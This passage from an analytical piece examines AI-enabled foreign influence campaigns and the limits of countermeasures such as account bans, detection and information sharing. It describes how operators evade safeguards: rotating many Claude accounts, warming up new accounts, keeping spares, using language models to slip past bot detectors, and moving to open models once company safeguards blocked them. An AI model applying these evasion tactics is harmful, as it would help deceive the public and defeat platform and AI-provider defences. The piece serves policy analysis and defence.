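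Detection may also be getting harder. *TeleTwin* (2026) explains that investigators used to look for signs such as many accounts posting the same link within a short time, but language models now make these signs easy to avoid. It cites a test in which bot detectors trained on older data were less accurate against a simulated network run by language models.

Companies also have their own reasons for publicising some campaigns. One of the Chinese operations that OpenAI exposed spread complaints that data centres raise electricity prices, and OpenAI depends on data centres. The campaign attracted little attention, and many Americans share the concern for reasons unrelated to China. OpenAI acknowledges that the concern already existed, but such reports could still lead people to dismiss genuine critics as part of a foreign campaign.

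### How well removals work

The main countermeasure is removal. Platforms suspend fake accounts, and AI companies ban the operators from using their models. Some removals are very large, such as X's takedown of a network of 200,000 accounts, which Jackson and Hendrix mention. But the number of accounts removed doesn't show how much influence the removal prevented.

The timing of a ban matters more than how much the campaign has published. X suspended the account that posted the Talarico video only after the video had 850,000 views, and suspension does not remove copies of the claim or correct people who have already seen it. Anthropic banned the French agency after it had published thousands of articles but before the sites had many readers, so the ban probably prevented more exposure.

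A ban also does little if the operator can replace an account quickly. If an account survives for 30 days and takes one day to replace, the operator has a working account 97% of the time (30 days out of 31). If it survives only one day, this falls to 50%. Operators can avoid the gap by keeping spare accounts, as one of the Chinese teams planned to do. The Malaysian platform made new accounts behave normally for a while before using them, and the Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts.

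Followers are harder to replace than accounts. If a platform removes an account that took six months to attract 10,000 followers, the operator can open another in minutes but has to find a new audience. Removals therefore do the most damage to campaigns that depend on lasting personas. They are less effective against a single false video, which can spread from a new account if influencers agree to share it.

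Operators can also get around AI companies' bans by switching to open models. In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), an Anthropic employee says that some operators have done so after the company's safeguards got in their way. The Malian government did this with a surveillance system, and propagandists could do the same. A ban may still delay operators and force them to use a less capable model, but no company can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

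Sharing information can make removals more effective. OpenAI's warning about the Kenyan operator, who had returned to its service after an earlier violation, helped Anthropic find his activity on Claude. Governments and independent researchers can also connect evidence from several companies. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (2026), DiResta criticises the United States for dismantling much of this capacity, including the State Department's Global Engagement Center.

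Fake accounts can raise the engagement figures that attract advertisers, so platforms do not always benefit from finding them. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues therefore propose continuous monitoring for coordinated behaviour, with public audits and financial penalties for platforms that don't comply. This monitoring does not require deciding which opinions are true, but real protesters also coordinate and post similar messages in bursts. A detector strict enough to catch a carefully run swarm of fake accounts might also silence some protesters, and a government could misuse it to silence more of them.
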